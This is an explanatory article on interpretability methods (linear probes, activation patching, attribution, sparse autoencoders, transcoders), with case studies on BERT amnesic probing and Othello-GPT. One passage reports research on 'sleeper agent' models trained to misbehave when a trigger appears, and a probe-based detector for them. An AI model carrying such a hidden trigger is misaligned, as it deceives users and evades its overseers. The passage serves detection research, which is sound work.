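# Probing and circuit attribution as ways of studying model internals

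## What a probe measures and what a circuit attribution measures

Probing and circuit attribution are techniques from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how models arrive at their outputs. Researchers use both to study the inside of neural networks, especially the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In probing, a researcher records the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer and trains a simple classifier to predict some property of the text from them, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. In circuit attribution, the researcher starts from one output and estimates how much each internal part contributed to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sorts interpretability methods by where they start. Some take a network apart and then look for the role of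 each part, and circuit attribution mostly belongs to this group. Others, including probing, start with a human concept and look for whatever corresponds to it inside the network.

Probing and circuit attribution measure different things, so they often disagree even when applied to the same model internals. A probing classifier can detect a concept perfectly in a model that doesn't use it, and can fail completely to detect a concept that the model does compute. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show both cases, but they require some definitions first.

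### From text to a score for the next token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) liken the connection between layers to a shared memory. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it without overwriting it.

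Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions. If h is the residual stream on entering the layer, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which complicates the algebra a little.) So the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Attribution depends heavily on this, because a sum splits into terms and each term comes from an identifiable block.

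Attention carries information from one token position to another. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". Attention matches the two occurrences of "Aunt" and brings forward "Sally", the word that followed the first. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix. The simplest nonlinear function used here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The kink at zero causes much of the difficulty in circuit analysis. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability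 of coming next.

An activation, from here on, is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position.

### The linear probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear classifier probe as a tool for seeing what the layers in the middle of a network contribute. The recipe has changed little since. Suppose the concept is "this prompt is harmful". A researcher collects prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs the model on all of them and saves the activation h at one chosen layer and token position. A standard fitting procedure then finds a vector of weights w and a single number b such that

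score = w·h + b

comes out high for the harmful prompts and low for the harmless ones. (The product w·h means: multiply each coordinate of h by its weight and add up the results.) The test uses fresh prompts that played no part in the fitting. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model itself stays exactly as it was.

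A high AUC means the concept is decodable from that activation. Researchers keep the classifier simple because a powerful one could compute the concept from other information in the activation. As Barez and colleagues point out, nobody could then tell whether the model had encoded the concept or the classifier had computed it. Even a simple probe can rely on something that only correlates with the labels. Their example is word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Such concerns led researchers to develop control tasks with random labels and experiments that erase the decoded information.

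Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so information from an early layer can remain readable many layers later. The layer with the highest probe accuracy therefore need not be the layer where the model forms the concept, and researchers who want to trace how the concept forms must use other criteria as well to choose a layer (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026).

### Ablation, patching and attribution

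Probe accuracy, however high, does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes.

In ablation, the bluntest method, the researcher removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures the difference. But the part may never take the value zero on real text, so the measured difference can reflect the unusual state as much as the part's importance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations. In patching, the replacement value comes from another run of the same model.

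*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". In the corrupted run, it completes a matching prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome". In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. If this moves the answer back toward "Paris", that activation carried information that matters for the answer. Both guides recommend measuring the effect with the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Most effects are roughly additive in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and flatten them elsewhere.

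Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. If two attention heads independently supply "Paris" and either is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies it. A researcher who ran only the corrupting test on each head would wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

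Patching takes at least one run per part, and a large model has an enormous number of parts. Attribution instead estimates the result of each run by multiplying the part's activation by the effect that a small increase in it would have on the output. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these effects. Barez and colleagues describe a version for the connections between parts, called edge attribution patching, which multiplies the effect by the difference between the clean and corrupted values. It needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass for the whole network. The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly, so it is inaccurate wherever the true response is nonlinear.

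Researchers use these scores to assemble a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that is supposed to produce a behaviour. They then test the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces what the full model does. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

### Two toy models

Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and its output is 2·h₁. h₂ is 1 when the text is French and 0 when it is not, and h₁ varies independently of the language. The activations (3, 1), (3, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0) then give outputs of 6, 6, 2 and 2. A probe with weights (0, 1) and b = −0.5 scores every French text +0.5 and every other text −0.5, so its AUC is 1. Ablating h₂ by setting it to zero leaves all four outputs unchanged, while ablating h₁ reduces them all to zero. Attribution also credits only h₁.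 For the activation (3, 1), h₁ gets 3 × 2 = 6 and h₂ gets 1 × 0 = 0.

The activation contains "French" and the output does not depend on it, so both measurements are correct. A probe result becomes wrong only when someone takes it to show that the model uses the information.

For the opposite case, let the inputs a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the output be ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). This computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The textbook *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives the same formula and notes that at least two ReLUs are needed.

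| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The concept is "a differs from b", and the model's output is exactly that concept. What can a linear probe on the inputs make of it? Its score is w₁a + w₂b plus a constant, and the AUC compares each of the two positive rows with each of the two negative ones. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the positive row leads by w₁. Going from (1, 1) to (0, 1), the positive row trails by w₁. The other two comparisons do the same with w₂. So whatever the weights, every comparison won comes with one lost, and the AUC is 0.5 for every linear probe that anyone could possibly fit. More data would not help. (Accuracy flatters the probe slightly: the rule "a or b" gets three rows out of four right.)

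A probe one layer later, on the two ReLU values, avoids this difficulty. Weights of 1 and 1 with b = −0.5 give the positive rows +0.5 and the negative rows −0.5, for an AUC of 1. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point with XOR, where no straight line separates the two classes in the input but a hidden layer maps the input into a space where one does. The 2016 probing paper similarly found that linear separability rose steadily with depth in trained networks. Its explanation was that a classifier network ends in a linear classification, so the earlier layers have to make the classes linearly separable.

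Attribution also misses an effect in this toy example: on the input (1, 1), a and b jointly keep the output at 0. Both ReLUs are exactly at zero, where software conventionally takes the slope to be zero, so a and b each get an attribution of 1 × 0 = 0. But patching a from 1 to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

The XOR toy proves that a linear probe can miss a concept that a model computes, but it is little evidence of how common such misses are in real models. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post on an AI alignment research forum, reports that linear probes on language models can pick up many XORs, including ones with no apparent use, such as "the statement is true" XOR "the text mentions a banana". One explanation in the comments is interference. If a model consistently represents *a* slightly differently when *b* is also present, a probe may be able to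 detect that small difference.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In the toys it was obvious what the parts were. A real MLP block has thousands of neurons, and many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few learned features:

z = ReLU(E·h + e)

ĥ = D·z + d

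Here z lists how active each feature is, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the matrices E and D and the offsets e and d come out of training. Each feature has a column of D, the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where the first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises having much active at once, and λ sets the balance. Nobody supplies labels. People look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name afterwards. The dictionary of features is usually much larger than the activation, and only a small part of it is active on any token. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE with 16,384 features on Google's Gemma-2-9B model. Ablation works on features too: in their experiment they subtracted each chosen feature's activation times its direction from the residual stream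 and let the model carry on from there.

Because an SAE reconstructs an activation, it describes the model's state at one point. A circuit has to explain how one state leads to the next, and there is usually an MLP block in between. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why the MLP makes this difficult. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames before the block seems to switch on some feature after it. Patching can confirm this on one prompt, but that doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later feature stays off in some texts where the Polish one is active. The effect of one feature on the other runs through many nonlinear neurons and changes from input to input. The XOR toy shows the same problem. At (1, 0) a small increase in a raises the output, and at (0, 1) it lowers it, so no single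 number describes the connection from a to the output.

A transcoder gets round this by learning the block's computation. Its equations have the form of an SAE's, but it takes in x, the input of the MLP block, and its training target is the block's output:

z = ReLU(E·x + e)

TC(x) = D·z + d

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

After training, the researcher can put the transcoder in the MLP's place and read connections off its weights. In the method of Dunefsky and colleagues, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is

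(activation of the earlier feature) × (its column of D · the later feature's row of E)

The first factor, the earlier feature's activation, depends on the prompt, while the second is fixed once training ends. If the fixed factor is 0.8 and the earlier feature has an activation of 3, the feature contributes 2.4. On a prompt where the feature is inactive, it contributes nothing, but the fixed factor is still 0.8 and still describes the model in general. In the XOR toy, the two ReLUs are already a perfect transcoder. Their input weights are fixed at 1 and −1 and their output weights at 1, so the input changes only which of the two is active.

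The fixed weights can be informative without any prompt. When Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's input weights by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments like "kowski", "owsky" and "zyk", so the feature evidently responds to Polish and similar surnames. They also judged 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. In that small sample, using transcoders to trace computation did not make the features harder to interpret.

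An attribution graph links such contributions on one prompt into paths that end at the score of the next token. The transcoder only approximates the block, so a connection between features in the graph may exist in the approximation but not in the model. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another.

### Two questions, and two ways to get a negative result

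A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can predict a concept from the activation at a given layer and position, across a labelled set of texts. This measurement does not involve the model's output. Circuit attribution measures how much each part of the model contributed to a particular output on a particular prompt. It does not refer to a concept, and a human names the parts afterwards. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) place the two methods on a scale with six levels of claim. Being readable by a given class of decoder is near the bottom, and changing behaviour by intervening on a feature is near the top. They add that the levels do not form a strict logical ladder, so more of the same evidence should not be expected to establish a higher-level claim.

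For some purposes, such as monitoring, a probe's measurement is enough, and there is no need to know which parts of the model caused the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and co-workers on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. MacDiarmid's team built a detector from the average difference in activations between paired prompts, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUC above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

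Trouble starts when a probing result is negative, partly because the phrase covers two different findings.

A probe's failure to find a concept may mean little, as the XOR toy shows. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point about language, citing work in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which two independent features, each present with probability p, share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, explaining 89 per cent of the variance of each at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains half, however rare they are. But a linear probe can look mediocre or excellent on the same representation, depending on the metric. At p = 0.1, h has an AUC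 of about 0.955 for ranking cases where f₁ is present above cases where it is absent.

A failed probe is still some evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept, but the evidence is weak if it comes from one linear probe at one layer. It is much stronger if nonlinear probes also fail at every layer. For a concept that decides between two next tokens, the failure of a linear probe on the final vector would also be strong evidence, because the difference between two logits is very nearly a linear function of that vector. This reasoning doesn't apply to concepts the model uses only in intermediate computation, which may not be linearly readable at any layer.

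The other finding is that a probe built on learned features performs worse than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activation. Tiwari and colleagues cite work that found no consistent advantage for SAE features over ordinary probing baselines. This result casts doubt on the dictionary of features rather than on the presence of the concept, which the ordinary probe finds. The loss can arise because the ordinary probe's score w·h splits into w·ĥ, which is a weighted sum of feature activations plus a constant, and w·(h − ĥ), which depends on whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A probe that uses all the features can match w·ĥ but has no access to the remainder. The remainder need not be small, since the SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used had a normalised squared error of 0.21. A sparse probe, which uses only a few features, loses more if the concept is spread over many of them.

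A probe comparison bears on circuits indirectly, because the nodes of an attribution graph are learned features, and the graph cannot show information that those features leave out. But the features often come from transcoders, which have a different training target from SAEs. A dictionary that is second-best for detecting harmful prompts could also still contain the units the model uses to pick its next word. Unlike a probe comparison, ablation and patching can test whether it does.

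## Grammar in BERT, where decodable information was not always used

Between 2016 and 2019, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers probed language models for many linguistic concepts and catalogued what the activations contained. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, soon became a popular model to study. Its training hides some of the words in a text, and the model has to predict them from the words on either side. BERT is not explicitly taught grammar, yet linear probes find a great deal of grammatical information in its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports typical figures for the last layer. A probe identified the part of speech (noun, verb and so on, in 12 classes) correctly for 92 per cent of words, where always guessing the most common class would score 32 per cent. For a word's grammatical role in the sentence, with 41 possible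 labels, probing scored 76 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for always guessing the most common label.

The probe might have learned the grammar by itself, rather than finding grammar that BERT had worked out. Even if BERT does work out the grammar of a sentence, it might not use it to choose words.

### Random labels as a check on the probe

A probe has many weights of its own and trains on a large set of labelled words, so it could memorise which words are usually nouns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise, using ELMo, a slightly older model built from recurrent networks.

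The control task uses labels that carry no grammatical information. Each distinct word is randomly assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps that tag wherever it occurs. "Run" might always get tag 17, whether it is a noun or a verb. A probe can do well on these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

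| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real grammatical tags about equally well, but the large MLP also learned 93 per cent of the random tags, so its lead of 0.1 percentage points over the linear probe is not evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, an MLP scored 92.3 per cent with the real labels and 93.0 per cent with random ones, so its selectivity was negative. Dropout, the most common precaution against overly powerful probes, did not reliably help.

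Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer had a selectivity of 31.4, against 26.0 for its first layer and 20.6 for an untrained network with random weights. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) and barely more accurate than on the untrained network (96.3), so on accuracy alone the second layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and the untrained network get more help from word identity, which is easier to recover there.

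Control tasks have also drawn criticism. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues objected that a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas its control label never changes, so the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation and looks little like a language problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A high control score can come from word identities in the activation as well as from the probe's capacity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov instead proposed measuring how much information it takes to transmit the probe together with the labels.

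Researchers still use controls of this kind, adapted to the concept being probed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position in a chain of reasoning, to check that the probes don't merely detect the position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUC averaged 0.284 higher than the controls'.

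### Tense in a task that did not need it

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built tasks in which knowing a particular concept could not help, to test whether models use the information that can be decoded from them.

Their models judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers took a standard collection of such pairs and kept only those whose main verbs were both in the past tense, which left about 70,000 for training. Since tense never varied, it could not help a model choose among the three answers. They then trained sentence encoders on these pairs and probed the resulting sentence vectors for tense, using other sentences in which past and present were equally common. The probe scored 82.8 per cent on one recurrent encoder, and 82.9 per cent when the same encoder was trained on an equal number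 of unrestricted pairs.

Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also ran a synthetic version with strings of the letters a and b, where the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a c into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance, though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller encoders kept less information about the c but did the task equally well, so spare capacity may partly explain why useless information survives.

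These models were small and none was BERT, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the general inference that a model needs whatever information a probe can decode from it. Ravichander and colleagues add that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. Elazar and colleagues go further, writing that a model cannot use information on which a probe does no better than chance. That claim is too strong for a linear probe, as the XOR toy example shows.

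### Amnesic probing, step by step

Elazar and colleagues wanted to know which decodable concepts BERT uses to predict words, so they erased each concept and measured the damage. For the erasing they used an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts with an ordinary linear probe, whose weights w point in the direction along which the probe reads the concept. The next step removes that direction from every activation:

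h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w))·w

Now w·h′ = 0 for every word, so this probe's score no longer varies. For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (0, 1), then h′ = (3, 0). But the concept may still be decodable along a different direction, so the algorithm trains a new probe on the altered activations and removes its direction too. It repeats this until a new probe does at most one point better than guessing the most common label. A probe for 12 classes has 12 weight vectors, so each round can remove 12 directions.

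BERT then predicts words from what is left. Because removing any directions could lower accuracy, Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. The table gives their results for the last layer. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly.

| Concept | Commonest label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right, random removal (%) | Words right, concept erased (%) |
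|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4. Erasing phrase boundaries did not lower it, even though the probe for phrase starts was 26 points more accurate than guessing. The probe for names was only 7 points more accurate than guessing, yet erasing names lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points.

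Across the six concepts, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and damage (p = 0.871). The test is weak because, with six data points, only a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 would have reached the usual threshold for significance. Ranking the concepts by damage also gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, which ranges from 738 down to 22. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking concepts by importance when the erasures differ so much in size.

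A further experiment avoids most of this problem. Elazar and colleagues used 60 rounds of INLP each time to erase the distinction between one part of speech and all the others. This time they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, and the intact model got 57 per cent right. Erasing "determiner or not" (words such as "the" and "a") lowered accuracy by 5.9 points and erasing "noun or not" by only 1.2, while erasing random directions never lowered it by more than 0.9. So the size of the erasure does not explain all of the damage. When they erased all 12 parts of speech at once, accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners and from 78 to 4 on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 on nouns. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

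When words were hidden, the phrase-boundary result was also slightly less clear. Erasing phrase-end information lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. For grammatical role, the comparison is uninformative. INLP nominally removed 820 directions, more than the 768 coordinates of a BERT activation, and both INLP and the random control left 4.7 per cent of words predicted correctly.

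The layer where a concept is easiest to decode was also a poor guide to where it matters. In 2019 Tenney, Das and Pavlick used probes to argue that BERT repeats the classical order of language processing, with parts of speech handled in early layers. When BERT can see the word, part of speech is easy to decode at all 12 layers, but Elazar and colleagues found that erasing it did the most damage at layer 11, a drop of 41 points. When the word was hidden, erasing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, though probes could decode it accurately only towards the final layers.

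### Removing too little or too much

These conclusions depend on erasure removing the concept and nothing else. A concept that the model uses can look unused if erasure leaves part of it in place, and if erasure also removes other information, any drop in performance may come from that loss instead.

INLP can remove too little or too much. It removes only information that linear probes can find, and Elazar and colleagues saw signs that some remained. When they erased part of speech at one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes at later layers had lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so those layers had recovered most of the information. To test whether INLP had removed too much, they gave the correct label back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. This restored the lost accuracy for the 12 parts of speech, but for grammatical role it brought the model back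 to only 74 per cent. The test is lenient because the part-of-speech label itself helps the model. With hidden words, the repaired model got 66 per cent right, 10 points better than the intact one, and such a gain could hide other losses.

Belrose and colleagues removed part of the problem with a formula in *LEACE* (2023). INLP searches for directions one probe at a time, but a linear probe loses all its information about a concept once the concept has zero covariance with every coordinate of the activation. For a yes-or-no concept, that means the average activation is the same for "yes" as for "no". LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves this. If μ is the overall average, δ the difference between the "yes" and "no" averages, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, the formula comes down to

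h′ = h − δ·(δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The fraction is a single number, so the edit moves every activation along only one direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE never needs more than one direction for a two-way concept. INLP used 36 directions for the start of a phrase. In the French toy from the previous section, the averages are (2, 1) for French texts and (2, 0) for the others. LEACE sets the second coordinate to 0.5 for every text, and the output, 2·h₁, correctly stays the same.

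Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that LEACE removes information in a more targeted way than INLP does, but it cannot remove information that is encoded nonlinearly. In the XOR toy, the inputs where a differs from b average (0.5, 0.5), and so do the inputs where they match. δ is therefore zero, so LEACE changes nothing and the output stays perfect. A researcher who relied on this test would conclude that the model does not use the concept it computes.

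### Measuring the erasure itself

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed measuring how well an intervention worked before drawing conclusions from it. Their test case was subject-verb agreement. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the model should prefer "locks" to "lock" because "boy" is singular, and the plural "keys" should make no difference. They trained separate validation probes, on data the intervention had not used, to detect whether each noun was singular or plural.

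Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention changed the target, here the grammatical number of "boy". After a perfect erasure, the validation probe should assign 50 per cent each to singular and plural. If it assigns singular a probability p, completeness is 1 − 2·|p − 0.5|, so a probe that still assigns 90 per cent to singular gives a completeness of 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the reading of "keys" changed, and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either is low.

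On BERT's last layer, INLP at its most reliable setting reached a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. At that completeness, the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83 per cent on average. INLP's reliability also varied widely between models, from 0.11 on GPT-2 to 0.84 on Pythia-1.4B. The methods that did best outside BERT change the activation until a nonlinear probe predicts the opposite value, rather than erasing information. They scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on GPT-2 and three Pythia models, but only about 0.5 on BERT, where a linear method that flips the value did best, with 0.83.

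Canby and colleagues also found that more complete interventions made BERT choose the wrong verb form more often. Part of that effect comes from the design of the interventions, because erasing grammatical number should at worst leave BERT choosing between "lock" and "locks" at chance, whereas flipping it can make nearly every answer wrong.

The low completeness matters most for older INLP studies in which erasure did not reduce performance. If a validation probe can still read the concept after erasure, the rest of the model may be able to as well, so the phrase-boundary result is weak evidence that BERT ignores phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues themselves suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers. The large losses for part of speech are more reliable, since leftover information would make them too small, although some of the damage may come from erasing correlated concepts.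 The completeness scores do not apply exactly to the older studies, because Canby and colleagues tested one grammatical concept, judged the erasures mainly with nonlinear probes, and did not include LEACE.

The more general finding that decodable information can go unused does not depend on INLP. Ravichander and colleagues established it by construction, and in 2026 Tiwari and colleagues found by ablation that a truthfulness probe gives weight to many features that hardly affect the model's answers.

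## The Othello-GPT board, where a failed probe was repaired by new labels

Linear probes failed to find the board position in Othello-GPT, although the model was computing it and using it to choose moves. This was the opposite of what happened in the BERT studies, where probes found information that the models did not always use.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can change squares some distance away. The model has eight layers, and its activations have 512 coordinates. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written only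 as the list of squares played, with no mention of a board, colours or rules.

After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising games cannot explain this low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on games missing from its training data was still only 0.02 per cent.

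### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong, from the best layer to the worst.

| Probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9 | 20.4–23.1 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 25.4–26.4 | 1.7–11.3 |

About 47 per cent of the squares held a disc. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time, so the linear probes had learned very little about colour. The nonlinear probe did far better than the linear ones on the trained model but hardly better on the untrained one, which suggests that it was not just computing the board from the list of moves.

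To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose one square and adjusted the activation at the last token by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe gave a different colour for that square. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information. Then they compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move and each missing legal move as an error. Over 1,000 test positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

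The activations evidently encoded the board, and changing that encoding changed the moves the model predicted. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

### A neuron that followed the turn

Nanda doubted this conclusion in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, because he expected models to represent concepts as directions in activation space. Before trying other labels, he used activation patching and looked at individual neurons, and noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. In both cases, the disc on E2 belonged to the player about to move and the disc on D1 to the opponent.

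*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared two ways of labelling the board for linear probes. With fixed colours as labels, the probes classified about 62 per cent of squares correctly at the earliest layer and about 75 per cent at every other layer. With each square labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy started at 90.9 per cent and reached 99.6 per cent.

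The new labels also made it simpler to edit the model's representation of the board. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 for the unedited model and 0.12 for gradient descent on a nonlinear probe. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors per position.

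### One square over two moves

Suppose F5 holds a black disc that neither of the next two moves flips. Let m be the activation's coordinate along the "mine versus yours" direction for F5, with m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and m = −1 if it belongs to the opponent. When Black is about to move, m is +1. One move later it is White's turn and m is −1, though the disc is still black. For a white disc, m goes from −1 to +1. Over the two turns m averages zero for either colour, so no fixed weight on m can separate black discs from white ones.

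Adding whose turn it is as an input doesn't help a linear probe. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let w and v be the probe's weights for m and t.

| Disc on F5 | Player to move | m | t | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | w + v |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −w − v |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −w + v |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | w − v |

The colour is the product m × t. This is the XOR toy example from the first section in different notation, so a linear probe's AUC is again 0.5 whatever its weights. A small nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda guesses that Li and colleagues' probe did so.

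If the probe is trained only on odd moves, t never varies, so the colour can be read directly from m. Nanda reports that a linear probe trained this way was almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on even moves once he reversed its output.

The original probing result was correct, since linear probes cannot decode fixed colour across both players' turns. But it was wrong to infer that the model had no linear representation of the board at all.

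### How the model computes the board

Circuit researchers could now trace how the model computes the new directions and how later computation uses them. Whether a square is empty is easy to compute. A square stays filled once someone plays there, so the model only needs to collect the moves played so far. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this. A probe for "empty or not" was 76.8 per cent accurate before those heads and 98.9 per cent accurate after them. Some heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the model tracks "mine" and "yours".

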